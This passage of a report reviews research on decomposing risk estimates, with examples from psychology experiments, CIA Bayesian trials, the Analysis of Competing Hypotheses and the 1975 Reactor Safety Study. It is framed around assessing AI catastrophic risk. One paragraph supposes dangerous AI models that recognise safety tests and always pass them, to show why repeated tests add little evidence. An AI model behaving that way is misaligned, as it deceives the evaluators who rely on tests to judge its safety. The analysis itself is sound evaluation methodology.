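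In this experiment, MacGregor and Armstrong tested only large extreme numbers, not tiny ones such as the chance of dying of botulism next year, which they put at one in 100 million. They saw a misprint in Armstrong's 1975 paper as evidence that people have poor intuition for large numbers. One question in that paper was about a contest in which Philadelphia pupils sent handwritten postcards to a radio station. The journal printed the number of postcards as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million, and later papers repeated the figure without comment.

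### Estimating probabilities

Two studies from 1993 come closer to risk assessment because they asked people for probability distributions, or how likely they thought different values of an unknown quantity were. MacGregor and Armstrong report that Hora, Dodd and Hora found splitting more accurate for three quantities of at least eight digits, one of them a drugstore chain's sales in Hawaii. They also report that participants in Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), *Divide and Conquer?*, rated the parts as easier to estimate than the whole, though this doesn't guarantee a better answer. Henrion and colleagues told their participants the US population, while MacGregor and Armstrong's participants had to guess it.

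In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, combining the business students' conditional judgments produced more accurate answers. The researchers measured accuracy with a quadratic scoring rule, a family of measures that includes the Brier score.

Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988), in *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability forecasts*, found no benefit from splitting forecasts of real-world events into parts. Their 36 participants forecast single and compound events directly, and judged conditional probabilities. The researchers then calculated forecasts of the compound events from the single-event and conditional probabilities. The calculated forecasts were no better calibrated than the direct ones, and no better at separating events that happened from events that didn't. Contrary to the researchers' expectations,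 participants forecast compound events about as well as simple ones.

The results probably differed partly because the business students' answers went into a weighted average, which moderates errors in a way that multiplying doesn't. The tasks also differed, since one group recalled facts and the other predicted events. With 36 untrained forecasters, Wright and colleagues could easily have missed a modest gain, but they would have been unlikely to miss one as large as the gain for car accidents.

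In their study, 29 of the 36 participants were better calibrated when they gave probabilities than when they gave odds, which is useful to know when filling in a chain.

### Judging a whole chain at once

An estimate split into parts only has to be more accurate than a holistic one, and people are bad at judging the probability of a chain of events holistically. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of events. Their choices implied that they overestimated the chance that all the events in a series would happen, and underestimated the chance that at least one would. For example, a bet that pays only if seven independent events all happen, each with a 90% chance, wins 48% of the time. Most people would probably think it more likely to win than a coin flip, because each event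 is so likely.

Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, measured how large the error is. He showed people three spinners, each partly black, and asked for the probability that all three arrows would stop in the black. The average answers, for spinners with equal black areas, were:

| Chance for each spinner | True chance for all three | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.34 |
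| 0.25 | 0.016 | 0.13 |
| 0.125 | 0.002 | 0.08 |

The answers were too high by a factor of nearly 3 in the first row and about 40 in the last. Across all his conditions, Fischhoff estimates that answers were too high by a factor of 2 for middling probabilities and 10 to 100 for very small ones.

People did about as badly when he described the chain as a real hazard, in which chemicals had to leak from a landfill, reach a person and make that person ill. Giving the probabilities as numbers or offering an imaginary $100 prize didn't help much. A chain can't be more likely than its least likely event, but in the versions with spinners, lotteries and plain numbers, only 22% of people respected that limit every time. The same people were much more accurate about a single spinner with a tiny black area, so small probabilities alone were not the problem.

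When any one success was enough, people instead underestimated the overall chance. Fischhoff asked people to estimate the chance that at least one of twelve spinners would stop in the black. Their average answer was 67%, but their own estimates for the individual spinners implied 99.6%.

Practice with the separate events doesn't seem to stop people from overestimating the probability that all of them will happen. In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013), people who had more experience with the events gave estimates that followed the true probabilities more closely but were still too high.

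These results complicate the comparison in this report's first section, where a chain gave 0.04% and a holistic estimate gave 1%. That 25-fold difference is within the range by which Fischhoff's participants overestimated very unlikely chains. If the second assessor was judging the same five steps at a glance, her 1% could easily be the mistaken figure. But if she was thinking of many possible routes, people's usual error would make her estimate too low.

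Multiplying was certain to give the right answer in Fischhoff's experiment, because the spinners were independent, people could see the probabilities, and the instructions said that all three arrows had to land in the black. Assessors of AI risk have to estimate the probabilities and how the steps depend on each other, and may be wrong about which steps are required. The experiments support multiplying on paper instead of in one's head, but they provide little evidence that the estimates being multiplied will be accurate.

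### Effects of the list itself

An assessor also has to decide which possibilities to write down, and the choice can change people's answers even when it adds no information. According to support theory, which Tversky and Koehler (1994) set out in *Support Theory*, people judge descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. If s(A) is the strength of the evidence that a description A brings to mind, then:

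judged probability of A rather than B = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

A more detailed description generally brings more evidence to mind. Suppose "death in an accident" has a support of 2 and "death from any other cause" has 8, so a person puts the probability of an accident at 2/10, or 20%. If the question instead reads "death in a traffic accident, by drowning, by electrocution or in any other accident", the support for the same event might rise to 4. The estimate would then be 4/12, or 33%. Listing the other causes in detail would lower it again.

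People might take a list of causes as a hint from the researcher that those causes matter. To rule that out, Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. The researchers hadn't chosen the digit, so it couldn't be a hint, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

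A risk assessor who lists five ways for the safeguards to fail will therefore tend to give failure a higher probability than one who just asks whether they will fail. She would tend to give a lower one if she listed five ways for them to hold. It isn't obvious which answer is closer to the truth, because an assessor without a list may forget important possibilities. But Redden and Frederick's *Unpacking Unpacking* (2011) found in six studies that adding detail often made an event seem less likely, especially if people already had the details in mind. They attribute this to longer descriptions being harder to take in, which people treat as a sign that the event is unlikely.

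The number of categories also affects the probabilities people assign. In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) report five studies in which people assigned probabilities to a set of possible outcomes. People tended to skew their answers toward an equal probability for every listed outcome, a bias known as partition dependence. Fox and Clemen think people start from equal probabilities and don't adjust far enough. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis also showed it.

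The wording of a question can produce the same effect. Fox and Rottenstreich found in 2003 that people's answers leaned toward one half when they were asked for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week, because the question seems to have two possible outcomes. Their answers leaned toward one seventh when they were asked for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which has seven. The replication *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* supported the general finding, though the effect depended more on context than the researchers had expected.

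*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* describes a model of such judgments that combines people's support for an event with a prior belief about all the events. A simple version is:

reported probability = (1 − w) × belief + w × (1/n)

Here n is the number of outcomes on the list and w is the strength of the pull. Suppose an assessor believes there is a 5% chance that the harm would be catastrophic, and w is 0.2. If the form asks a yes-or-no question, she reports 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50%, or 14%. If the form instead lists "catastrophic" as the worst of five levels of harm, she reports 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20%, or 8%. Her final risk estimate would differ by a factor of 1.75 depending on how many outcomes the form listed.

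Each step in this report's chains is a yes-or-no question, which pulls every answer toward 50%. Assessors could check for this bias by asking about the same step in both formats. Fox and Clemen also connect the bias to fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to list the causes of a failure. People using these diagrams give too little weight to causes that are missing from them.

### Whether the gains carry over to forecasts

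*The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, an online essay, argues that these experiments tell us little about multiplying conditional probabilities, the kind of decomposition that many forecasters now use. The positive results mostly come from estimating quantities, or from splitting sales figures and similar series into a trend and seasonal swings. The essay quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who found that only a few studies had compared forecasts made in parts with those of a control group that forecast the whole at once.

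The objection seems right about the evidence. Wright and colleagues came closest to testing multiplied forecasts, and they found no gain. One reader of the essay replied that the only rational way to forecast the winner of the football World Cup is to work out a team's chances of winning each match. But the tournament's rules fix which matches a team has to win, and past matches provide data on its chances. An assessor of catastrophic risk rarely has comparable rules or data.

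The essay suggests a direct test in which four forecasters spend 20 minutes on each question and a random choice decides whether they split it into parts. They could produce 70 forecasts in under six hours. A later section covers more recent work comparing split and unsplit forecasts by AI systems.

Another reader pointed out that splitting a question makes people think about it for longer, so extra effort might explain any gain. The 1975 experiment allows a rough check, because its three sets of students worked under different conditions. Armstrong and colleagues told the first set that the task would take less than 15 minutes, and told the third to use the full 15 minutes whether or not their question was split. On the tobacco question, splitting reduced the median error ratio from 103.2 to 2.1 in the first set, but only from 9.0 to 5.7 in the third. On the film question, it reduced the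 ratio from 21.1 to 2.1 in the first set and from 5.1 to 2.7 in the third.

One would expect this if much of the benefit came from making hasty people slow down, but the evidence is weak. Each version had only about 25 students in each set, and the sets also differed in the number, wording and order of the questions.

The 1988 study, by contrast, suggests that the structure itself helped, unless working through a formula took longer. People who listed relevant factors also had to think about the parts of the problem, but those with a complete formula generally did better.

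Baron (1991), in *When does algorithmic decomposition help?*, accepts that splitting an estimate extends people's thinking. He expects it to help when they would otherwise think poorly, but says it may get in the way when their thinking is already adequate. If he is right, splitting will improve accuracy less for a team that has studied a model for weeks than for a student with fifteen minutes, although the team may still want to split the question to find out where its members disagree.

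In most of these experiments, the researchers wrote the split, often after choosing parts that people were likely to know something about. Risk assessors have to design their own splits. Armstrong and colleagues compared 11 people who split two problems themselves with 11 who received a ready-made split. Those who made their own did worse on both problems, but the differences were not statistically significant. *On the Value of Synthetic Judgments* warns that forcing a split on a problem, at the cost of conceptual simplicity, may lead to worse conclusions than direct judgment.

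Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989), in *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, trained people to build their own formulas for checking a numerical estimate that someone had given them. The results suggested that people could learn to build complete and useful formulas. But a wrong fact in one part of a formula could still seriously bias the answer, however well the formula was built.

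## Intelligence analysts: Bayesian updating and competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have tried having working analysts split judgments into parts, on questions such as whether one country is about to attack another. They usually divide the evidence rather than the steps leading to the outcome. An analyst judges what each report or event implies about two or more competing hypotheses, and a rule combines those judgments. Assessors of an AI model have a similar task when they must decide from many test results whether the model is safe.

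### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the other is true. Bayes' rule, written with odds, is then:

revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In *A Theorem for Prediction*, the CIA analyst Jack Zlotnick explains Bayes' rule with two boxes of red and blue poker chips. One box is 60% red and the other is 40% red. A gambler has one of them but doesn't know which, so the odds that he has the mostly red box start at 1 to 1. Each red chip he draws multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each blue chip divides them by 1.5. After 12 red and 8 blue chips, the odds are 1.5^4, or about 5 to 1. After 56 red and 44 blue, they are 1.5^12, or about 130 to 1.

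Real evidence is often much weaker. Schweitzer, in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, gives the example of an analyst who thinks there is a 10% chance that Israel is planning to attack Syria within 30 days. Israel's finance minister then says that the economy is one of war and scarcity. The analyst puts the chance of hearing this at 99% if Israel is planning an attack and 80% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.8, or about 1.24, so the statement raises the analyst's estimate only from 10% to 12%. The minister would probably have said the same thing if Israel weren't planning an attack.

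### Edwards's simulated war room

In the 1960s the psychologist Ward Edwards proposed a system he called probabilistic information processing, in which people judge likelihood ratios and a computer multiplies them. He thought people were too cautious when they combined evidence in their heads. In one poker-chip experiment, people who had seen enough chips to justify a probability above 99.99% gave only 80% to 90%.

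*Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems* (Edwards, 1966) tested the idea on 34 students trained as experts on an imaginary world of 1975. They worked through 18 scenarios, each with 60 reports from radar, satellites and spies, and compared five possible wars with continued peace. One group rated how much more likely each report was under war than under peace, and a computer combined the ratings. The other three groups combined the evidence themselves and gave their answers as odds, probabilities or fair prices for insurance against war.

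Edwards first planned to ask for the probability of each report under each hypothesis, but he and his colleagues found they couldn't estimate these. A report that a diplomatic cake was decorated with candied edelweiss is less probable than one that mentions only candied flowers, though the extra detail isn't evidence for or against war. Such details cancel out in the ratio of a report's probabilities under two hypotheses.

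All four groups largely agreed on which way the evidence pointed, but the computer's odds were far more extreme. When it gave odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a war, the other groups' answers corresponded to odds of between 1.9 to 1 and 4.6 to 1. Edwards called his system at least twice as efficient as the next best, but by "efficient" he meant only that the same evidence moved the odds further. The imaginary world had no right answer, so the more extreme odds could have been overconfident. A smaller experiment, in which he could calculate the right answer, gives better evidence. Multiplying people's likelihood ratios produced odds roughly comparable to the right answer, though sometimes too extreme and sometimes not extreme enough. These were far more accurate than the odds people gave themselves.

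Edwards also retrained 11 of the students and showed six of them the running total while they rated the evidence. Their final odds were less extreme than those of the five who couldn't see it. The six seem to have chosen their ratings partly to produce a total they found reasonable, which defeats the purpose of splitting the judgment.

### The CIA trials

In 1967 the CIA's Office of Current Intelligence began applying Bayes' theorem to past crises. Zlotnick describes its retrospective analysis of the months before the Cuban missile crisis, which started in January 1962 with odds of 10 to 1 against the Soviet Union soon shipping strategic missiles to Cuba. Based on the evidence that followed, the odds against fell to 3 to 1 by mid-September and were even by the end of the first week of October, about a week before aerial photographs confirmed the missiles.

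The formula would not have overturned the official estimate of September 1962, since the missiles were unlikely under both. It might still have shown policymakers that the odds were changing fast. But the people who rated the evidence in 1967 knew the outcome, which could easily have influenced their numbers.

The replay also showed how much the starting odds can matter. By mid-September the evidence had multiplied the odds by only about 3.3. An analyst who started at 2 to 1 against the missiles, instead of 10 to 1, would have ended at 5 to 3 in favour. Zlotnick suggests that when there is so little evidence, the analyst may do best to report how far it has shifted the odds.

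Fisk, in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*, describes a test of Bayesian updating on a question whose answer was not yet known. On 30 August 1969, six senior analysts from six CIA offices estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would attack China in September. Their estimates ranged from 20% to 85%. Each week they gave a new direct estimate, listed the events that had influenced them, and judged how likely each event on the combined list would be if an attack was coming and if it was not. These judgments were then used to update each analyst's starting estimate with a version of Bayes' rule.

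No attack came, so lower estimates were closer to the truth. The calculated probability always stayed below the direct estimate for five of the six analysts, and always above it for the one who had started at 85%. This is weak evidence for the method, because all six were answering one question with one outcome, and any procedure that tended to lower the estimates would have done well. Fisk doesn't claim that the trial proved the method better at forecasting.

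Schweitzer describes regular reports that the CIA's Office of Political Research later produced on possible fighting in Vietnam, between the Soviet Union and China, and in the Middle East up to June 1976. He says the calculations usually moved toward "no hostilities" sooner than the analysts' intuition did. None of the hypothesized hostilities occurred during the periods studied, so the only successful predictions in the reports were that hostilities would not occur.

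In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, Zlotnick explains why such a record is weak evidence. Situations usually change little from week to week, so someone who always predicts no war will look good until a war starts. Testing the method properly would require many surprises, which researchers can't identify in advance. Forecasts of AI catastrophe have the same problem.

He also describes how strong evidence can become weak just before a crisis. Suppose a large country threatens a small neighbour and then moves troops to the border. The earlier threats have already ruled out a peaceful explanation, so the only remaining alternative to invasion is heavy pressure without an invasion. Troop movements are almost as likely under that alternative, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. An analyst can therefore apply Bayes' rule correctly and barely change the odds on the eve of an invasion.

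### Counting the same evidence twice

Analysts can multiply likelihood ratios only if each one is conditional on the earlier evidence, just as the probability of each step in a chain has to be conditional on the steps before it. Edwards points out that correlated evidence isn't always a problem. If Russia cancels all army leave and recalls its diplomats from Washington, the two events may occur together only because war is coming, and analysts can then give each its full weight. But when a murder suspect is left-handed and the killer struck from the left, an investigator has to judge the two facts together, because each is stronger evidence given the other.

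The usual danger with intelligence reports is giving too much weight to repetition. Before 1962, agents and refugees had reported missiles in Cuba more than 200 times, and aerial photography had confirmed none of the reports. Giving each report a likelihood ratio of just 1.1 would have multiplied the odds by about 190 million. In the CIA's model, analysts therefore counted events instead of reports. They merged items so closely linked that rating them separately would be double counting, and used the number of reports only to judge how reliable the evidence was. In Schweitzer's project, analysts who thought two items overlapped rated only one of them.

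The same mistake is possible with safety tests. Suppose that safe models always pass a test, that half of all dangerous models recognise tests and always pass, and that the other half fail each test 50% of the time. A dangerous model then has a 75% chance of passing one test, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.75, or 1.33, in favour of safety. Multiplying the ratios for ten passes gives about 18 to 1. The correct ratio is about 2 to 1, because half of the dangerous models would pass all ten tests. More tests of the same kind could never raise it above 2 to 1.

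### The Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

The technique that intelligence agencies have promoted most heavily in recent decades uses a matrix instead of a formula. Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, designed the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for or favour evidence that supports what one already believes. It has eight steps:

1. List all the possible hypotheses.
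2. List the significant evidence.
3. Make a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence, and rate how consistent each item is with each hypothesis.
4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up the inconsistent ratings in each column. The hypothesis with the fewest points against it is the most likely.
6. Check whether the conclusion depends on how one reads a few critical items.
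7. Report the conclusions.
8. Identify future events to watch for.

Step 5 departs furthest from Bayes' rule, because evidence in favour of a hypothesis scores nothing. Heuer's reasoning was that evidence can disprove a hypothesis but can't confirm it. This invented example shows what can go wrong when an analyst has to decide whether a country will attack or is bluffing:

| Evidence | Probability if attacking | Probability if bluffing | Likelihood ratio for attack | ACH score, attack | ACH score, bluff |
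|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent items, each | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| One further item | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −1 | 0 |

The matrix favours a bluff, since only the attack hypothesis has a point against it. But if the two hypotheses were equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives odds of 1.8^4 × 0.4, or about 4.2 to 1, in favour of an attack, a probability of 81%.

ACH also has no step for entering the starting odds. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) points out that ACH doesn't define "consistent". One analyst might take it to mean the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, another the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, and a third how well the two seem to match. ACH also has no method for handling overlapping evidence. The paper cites an experiment by Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin in which people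 using ACH tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent. Making the overlap more obvious strengthened the tendency.

### Tests of the matrix

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 UK intelligence analysts to use ACH or not. The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a detained man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, how common 12 traits were in each tribe, and which of those traits the man had. If the traits are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives the four tribes probabilities of 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

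The analysts who used ACH were off by 26 percentage points on average, and the control group by 21. With only 25 people in each group, the difference could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 2-point advantage for ACH to an 11-point disadvantage, so the experiment rules out a large benefit but not a small one. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the control group. Support theory predicts totals above 100%.

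Dhami and colleagues also found that the analysts trained in ACH did not follow all of its steps, while four in five of the control group arranged the evidence in a similar matrix without being told to. The two groups therefore worked more alike than you would expect from the study's design, which would tend to hide any effect of the matrix, good or bad.

This experiment gave exact percentages, which real evidence doesn't come with. Karvetski and Mandel addressed that limitation by asking 227 Canadian graduates to judge six cases in which a graffiti suspect was either a gang member or a street artist. The evidence was a background check described in words such as "likely", plus two informants with reliability ratings. Each participant first translated the words and ratings into probabilities, so the researchers could compare the final answers with what Bayes' rule implied from that person's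 own probabilities. Because the cases had no true answers, their experiment measured consistency, not accuracy.

ACH brought no benefit on any measure. When the same evidence appeared in two cases with the hypotheses swapped, people's answers differed by an average of 22 percentage points with ACH and 18 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. People using ACH also gave weight to claims they had rated as no better than a coin flip, which moved their scores about 30% as much as claims they considered certain. Both groups were as cautious as Edwards would have expected. Their own readings of the evidence implied probabilities averaging 33 points away from 50%, but their answers, once adjusted to add up to 100%, averaged only 13 points away.

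These participants were not analysts and had only a brief introduction to ACH. Karvetski and Mandel also cite Whitesmith (2019), who tested ACH on an intelligence scenario and found that it reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which evidence arrives.

In 2024, researchers tested parts of the case for ACH, but not the whole technique. They gave 161 students and staff at a UK university the same evidence in three layouts. People were least likely to rely only on supporting evidence when the hypotheses were in rows and the evidence in columns, the reverse of Heuer's matrix. The researchers then gave similar problems to 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets. About two-thirds already weighed evidence both for and against each hypothesis, and only 19% relied on supporting evidence alone. Nearly all who weighed both sides changed their answer when the credibility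 of the evidence changed. Only about nine participants counted just the inconsistent evidence, as ACH recommends, and a third of them changed their answer.

### Correcting and averaging the answers

A simpler way to improve such judgments is to correct them afterwards. If an analyst gives four competing hypotheses probabilities of 50%, 40%, 40% and 20%, the total is 150%, so we can tell there is an error without knowing which hypothesis is true. Subtracting 12.5 points from each brings the total to 100% while changing the answers as little as possible, though dividing each by 1.5 also works. Adjusting probabilities to make them consistent is called coherence correction, and it removed about a third of the error in the experiment with the four tribes.

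Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced the error further, and most of the gain came from the first three analysts. The table's figures for the two simple rules follow from the correct probabilities.

| Source of the four probabilities | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 33 |
| Analysts using ACH | 26 |
| Analysts in the control group | 21 |
| Individual analysts in both groups, after subtraction | 15 |
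| 25% for every tribe | 13.5 |
| Each tribe's share of the population | 9.5 |
| Average of all 50 corrected answers | 9 |

Even after the correction, a typical analyst did slightly worse than someone who ignored all the evidence and gave each of the four possibilities 25%. The average of 50 analysts' estimates was about as good as using the population shares as the answer. Karvetski and Mandel report that the ACH group was less likely than the control group to use those shares.

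Averaging also reduced the error of random numbers, because it pulls every answer toward 25%. But averaging more analysts' answers also improved the ranking of the four tribes, which did not happen with random numbers. The analysts had apparently learned something from the evidence, though their individual errors mostly hid it.

Coherence correction is harder to apply to a chain of required steps, because the probabilities of the steps don't have to add up to a fixed total. An assessor can only compare their product with a separate estimate for the whole chain, as with the 0.04% and 1% in the first section.

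### The value of a written record

Apart from any gain in accuracy, supporters say these methods help analysts see where and why they disagree. Before the 1969 trial, the CIA's analysts argued about who had overlooked what, and nobody could settle these arguments because there was no record. Afterwards, Fisk could see that one analyst had treated the Soviet premier's visit to Peking as irrelevant, while another took it as a strong sign that war would not come. He called the method "a kind of accounting system for intelligence analysis". Analysts told him they had learned about lines of argument they would otherwise have missed. Schweitzer likewise found that what looked like unresolvable differences of opinion were often disagreements about what particular items of evidence meant.

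With the Bayesian method, the final probability is calculated from the recorded ratings, so a reviewer can change one rating and see how the probability changes. But the method depends on honest ratings. Schweitzer says that analysts occasionally chose ratings to produce the result they wanted when the charts identified them by name. His office removed the names and gave the analysts a separate chart for their hunches, which almost entirely solved the problem.

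An ACH matrix is a weaker record because the analyst judges the final probabilities separately, and they may have little to do with the matrix. In the experiment with the four tribes, the analysts who used ACH were much better at recognising which traits were informative. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with the traits' actual usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the control group. In the control group, people who rated the traits well also tended to give more accurate probabilities, but in the ACH group there was almost no such connection. A reviewer who checked an ACH analyst's ratings would therefore have learned very little about whether to trust the conclusion.

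## The Reactor Safety Study of 1975

Decomposition has been tested for longer in nuclear power than in intelligence analysis, because reactors have run for decades since engineers first calculated the chance of a meltdown. Before that, regulators relied on a holistic estimate. In 1957, the US study WASH-740 found that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the probability of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor per year, while admitting that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

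In 1972 the Commission began trying to split the question. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, directed 60 people for three years at a cost of about $4 million. The Commission's successor, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published the results in the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and melts, at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. They estimated a probability of about one in a billion for the worst accident they calculated, which would cause 3,300 deaths. That is a thousand times lower than the polled experts' figure for a similar death toll, though the two studies defined the accident differently.

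### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with a first failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches wherever a safety system could either work or fail. Four systems give 2^4, or 16, possible sequences. Some of these are impossible, such as those in which the emergency cooling works without electricity, and deleting them roughly halves the tree. Each remaining sequence is a chain of steps that must all happen, and the sequences that end in a meltdown are alternative routes to it.

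A fault tree works backward from the failure of one safeguard to its possible causes. For example, the emergency systems lose power if either the alternating current that drives them or the direct current that controls them fails. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of losing power is about two in 1,000. The alternating current fails only if the grid and the plant's own diesel generators both fail, so the analyst multiplies those two probabilities. The tree continues down to parts with known failure rates. Reactors had not run long enough to provide most of these rates, so the team also used records from fossil-fuel and chemical plants.

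One of the study's sequences has three steps:

1. The plant loses its connection to the grid, which happens about 0.2 times a year.
2. The auxiliary feedwater system, which supplies backup cooling water, fails. Without grid power, the probability is 0.00015.
3. Nobody restores grid power within about an hour. The probability is 0.2.

The product is 0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2 = 0.000006, or six in a million per reactor per year.

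The second number is a conditional probability. With grid power available, the feedwater system would fail 0.00004 of the time. Without grid power, some of the pumps depend on diesel generators, and at this plant two reactors shared one of those generators. An analyst who used the failure rate for normal grid power would have calculated 1.6 in a million, almost four times too low.

Engineers could also use the trees to find the failures that mattered most. The study covered two reactor designs. In one, a pressurized-water reactor, small leaks were about seven times as likely to cause a melt as large pipe breaks. The most likely cause of a large radioactive release was the failure of two valves in series, one of which could have failed unnoticed. Testing the valves every month would make this double failure about 20 times less likely.

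### When safeguards fail together

If four safeguards each fail one time in ten, and their failures are independent, all four fail together one time in 10,000. A 1% chance of a fire that would defeat all four raises the probability of total failure to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 1%, which is a hundred times higher. A fifth safeguard would hardly help if the same fire would defeat it too.

A fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in March 1975 was an example of common-cause failure. It burned cables serving several safety systems, and the operators had to improvise to keep the fuel cool.

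Rasmussen's team dealt with common causes partly by building them into the trees. Where the failure of one system would disable another, they set the second system's failure probability to 1. They also looked for shared hardware, and for cases where the same operator or maintenance job could disable several parts.

For dependencies between failures that it couldn't model, the Reactor Safety Study sometimes calculated a lower and an upper limit on the probability that the parts would fail together, and took the geometric mean, the square root of the product. For example, a single control rod, which helps to shut the reactor down, fails about one time in 10,000. If rods fail independently, three neighbouring rods all fail one time in a trillion, which is the lower limit. If 1% of single failures affect every rod, all three fail one time in a million, which is the upper limit. The geometric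 mean is one in a billion.

In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The lower limit was absurdly low, and nothing justified placing the answer midway between the two limits on a logarithmic scale. An ordinary average of the two limits would have been 500 times higher.

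Later analysts have relied more on records of failures that occurred together. In the simplest method, the beta-factor model, they assume that a fixed share of a component's failures also disable its duplicates. If four safeguards each fail one time in ten and that share is 10%, the chance that all four fail together is again about 1%.

### The Lewis review

The NRC had asked the physicist Harold Lewis to lead a review of the study by a group that included past critics and defenders. The group considered event trees and fault trees sound and wanted the NRC to use them more, but couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low. The study's team had probably underestimated common-cause failures, which would make its risk estimate too low. But it had also given operators no credit for improvising, as they did at Browns Ferry, and had used cautious regulatory assumptions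 throughout, both of which would raise the estimate.

The reviewers were sure, however, that the study "greatly understated" its uncertainty. Rasmussen's team said its results could be off by a factor of 5 in either direction. Many of the failure rates used in the trees were uncertain by a factor of 3 to 10 in either direction, so the claim depended on errors cancelling out. The team had also examined only two reactors in detail and applied the results to 100.

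The reviewers disagreed about how much it mattered that the trees could never be complete. Since 1975, nobody had found a new accident sequence that would double or triple the estimated risk, but some reviewers had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". One of them, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than the limit set by experience.

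The US power industry's research institute, EPRI, was more confident in the study's numbers. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the results could be too optimistic by at most a factor of 4, and were more likely too pessimistic. The NRC agreed with the Lewis Committee about how the study had presented its results, and in January 1979 it withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary, which had compared the danger from 100 reactors to that from meteorites.

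### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The normal supply of cooling water failed, a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. Corradini, Ott and colleagues report that at least 45% of the core melted.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island showed that the study's fault and event trees had been a good guide to priorities. The accident combined an interruption to normal operation, a small leak and human error, all of which the study had identified as important contributors to the risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC had given these three too little attention in its research and regulation.

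The study was less accurate about how such an accident would unfold. Rasmussen's team had assumed that a core would melt completely or not at all, and that a molten core would eventually break through the reactor vessel and the concrete floor. At Three Mile Island, the melting stopped partway and the vessel held. The emergency pumps also worked until operators turned them down. A fault tree for the pumps includes that possibility only if an analyst thinks of it.

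A single accident is also some evidence about the overall rate. If American reactors had run for about 500 reactor-years by then (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), a rate of one in 20,000 would give a 2.5% chance of at least one core melt. A rate five times higher, the top of the study's range, would give 12%. The accident therefore favoured the higher rate, under which it was nearly five times as likely.

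### Predicted and observed melts

The prediction can now be checked against decades more experience by dividing the number of accidents by the number of reactor-years, but people disagree about which accidents to count. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* starts with ten core melts. The Institution of Mechanical Engineers (IMechE) used three for an earlier estimate, including one at Windscale, a British reactor that made plutonium for weapons. The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* also counts three, with Fukushima in place of Windscale. Three reactors melted at Fukushima, so counting reactors instead of plants gives five.

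| Count | Melts or accidents | One per how many reactor-years | Compared with the study's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visualizing Energy | 10 | 1,900 | 10.5 times higher |
| World Nuclear Association, counting each Fukushima reactor | 5 | 3,700 | 5.4 times higher |
| IMechE | 3 | 4,600 | 4.3 times higher |
| World Nuclear Association | 3 | 6,200 | 3.2 times higher |

All four rates are higher than the study's central estimate. Two are within its stated factor of 5 and two are outside it, so whether the estimate was as accurate as the study claimed depends on which count is used.

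There are good arguments for the lower counts. Visualizing Energy points out that most of the ten melts it counts happened in the industry's early years, many of them at experimental reactors, and that designs and regulation have improved since. It is also reasonable to treat Fukushima as one accident, because a single earthquake and tsunami caused all three melts. But a risk assessment should include common causes such as the tsunami, and an estimate of the expected number of melted reactors has to count all three.

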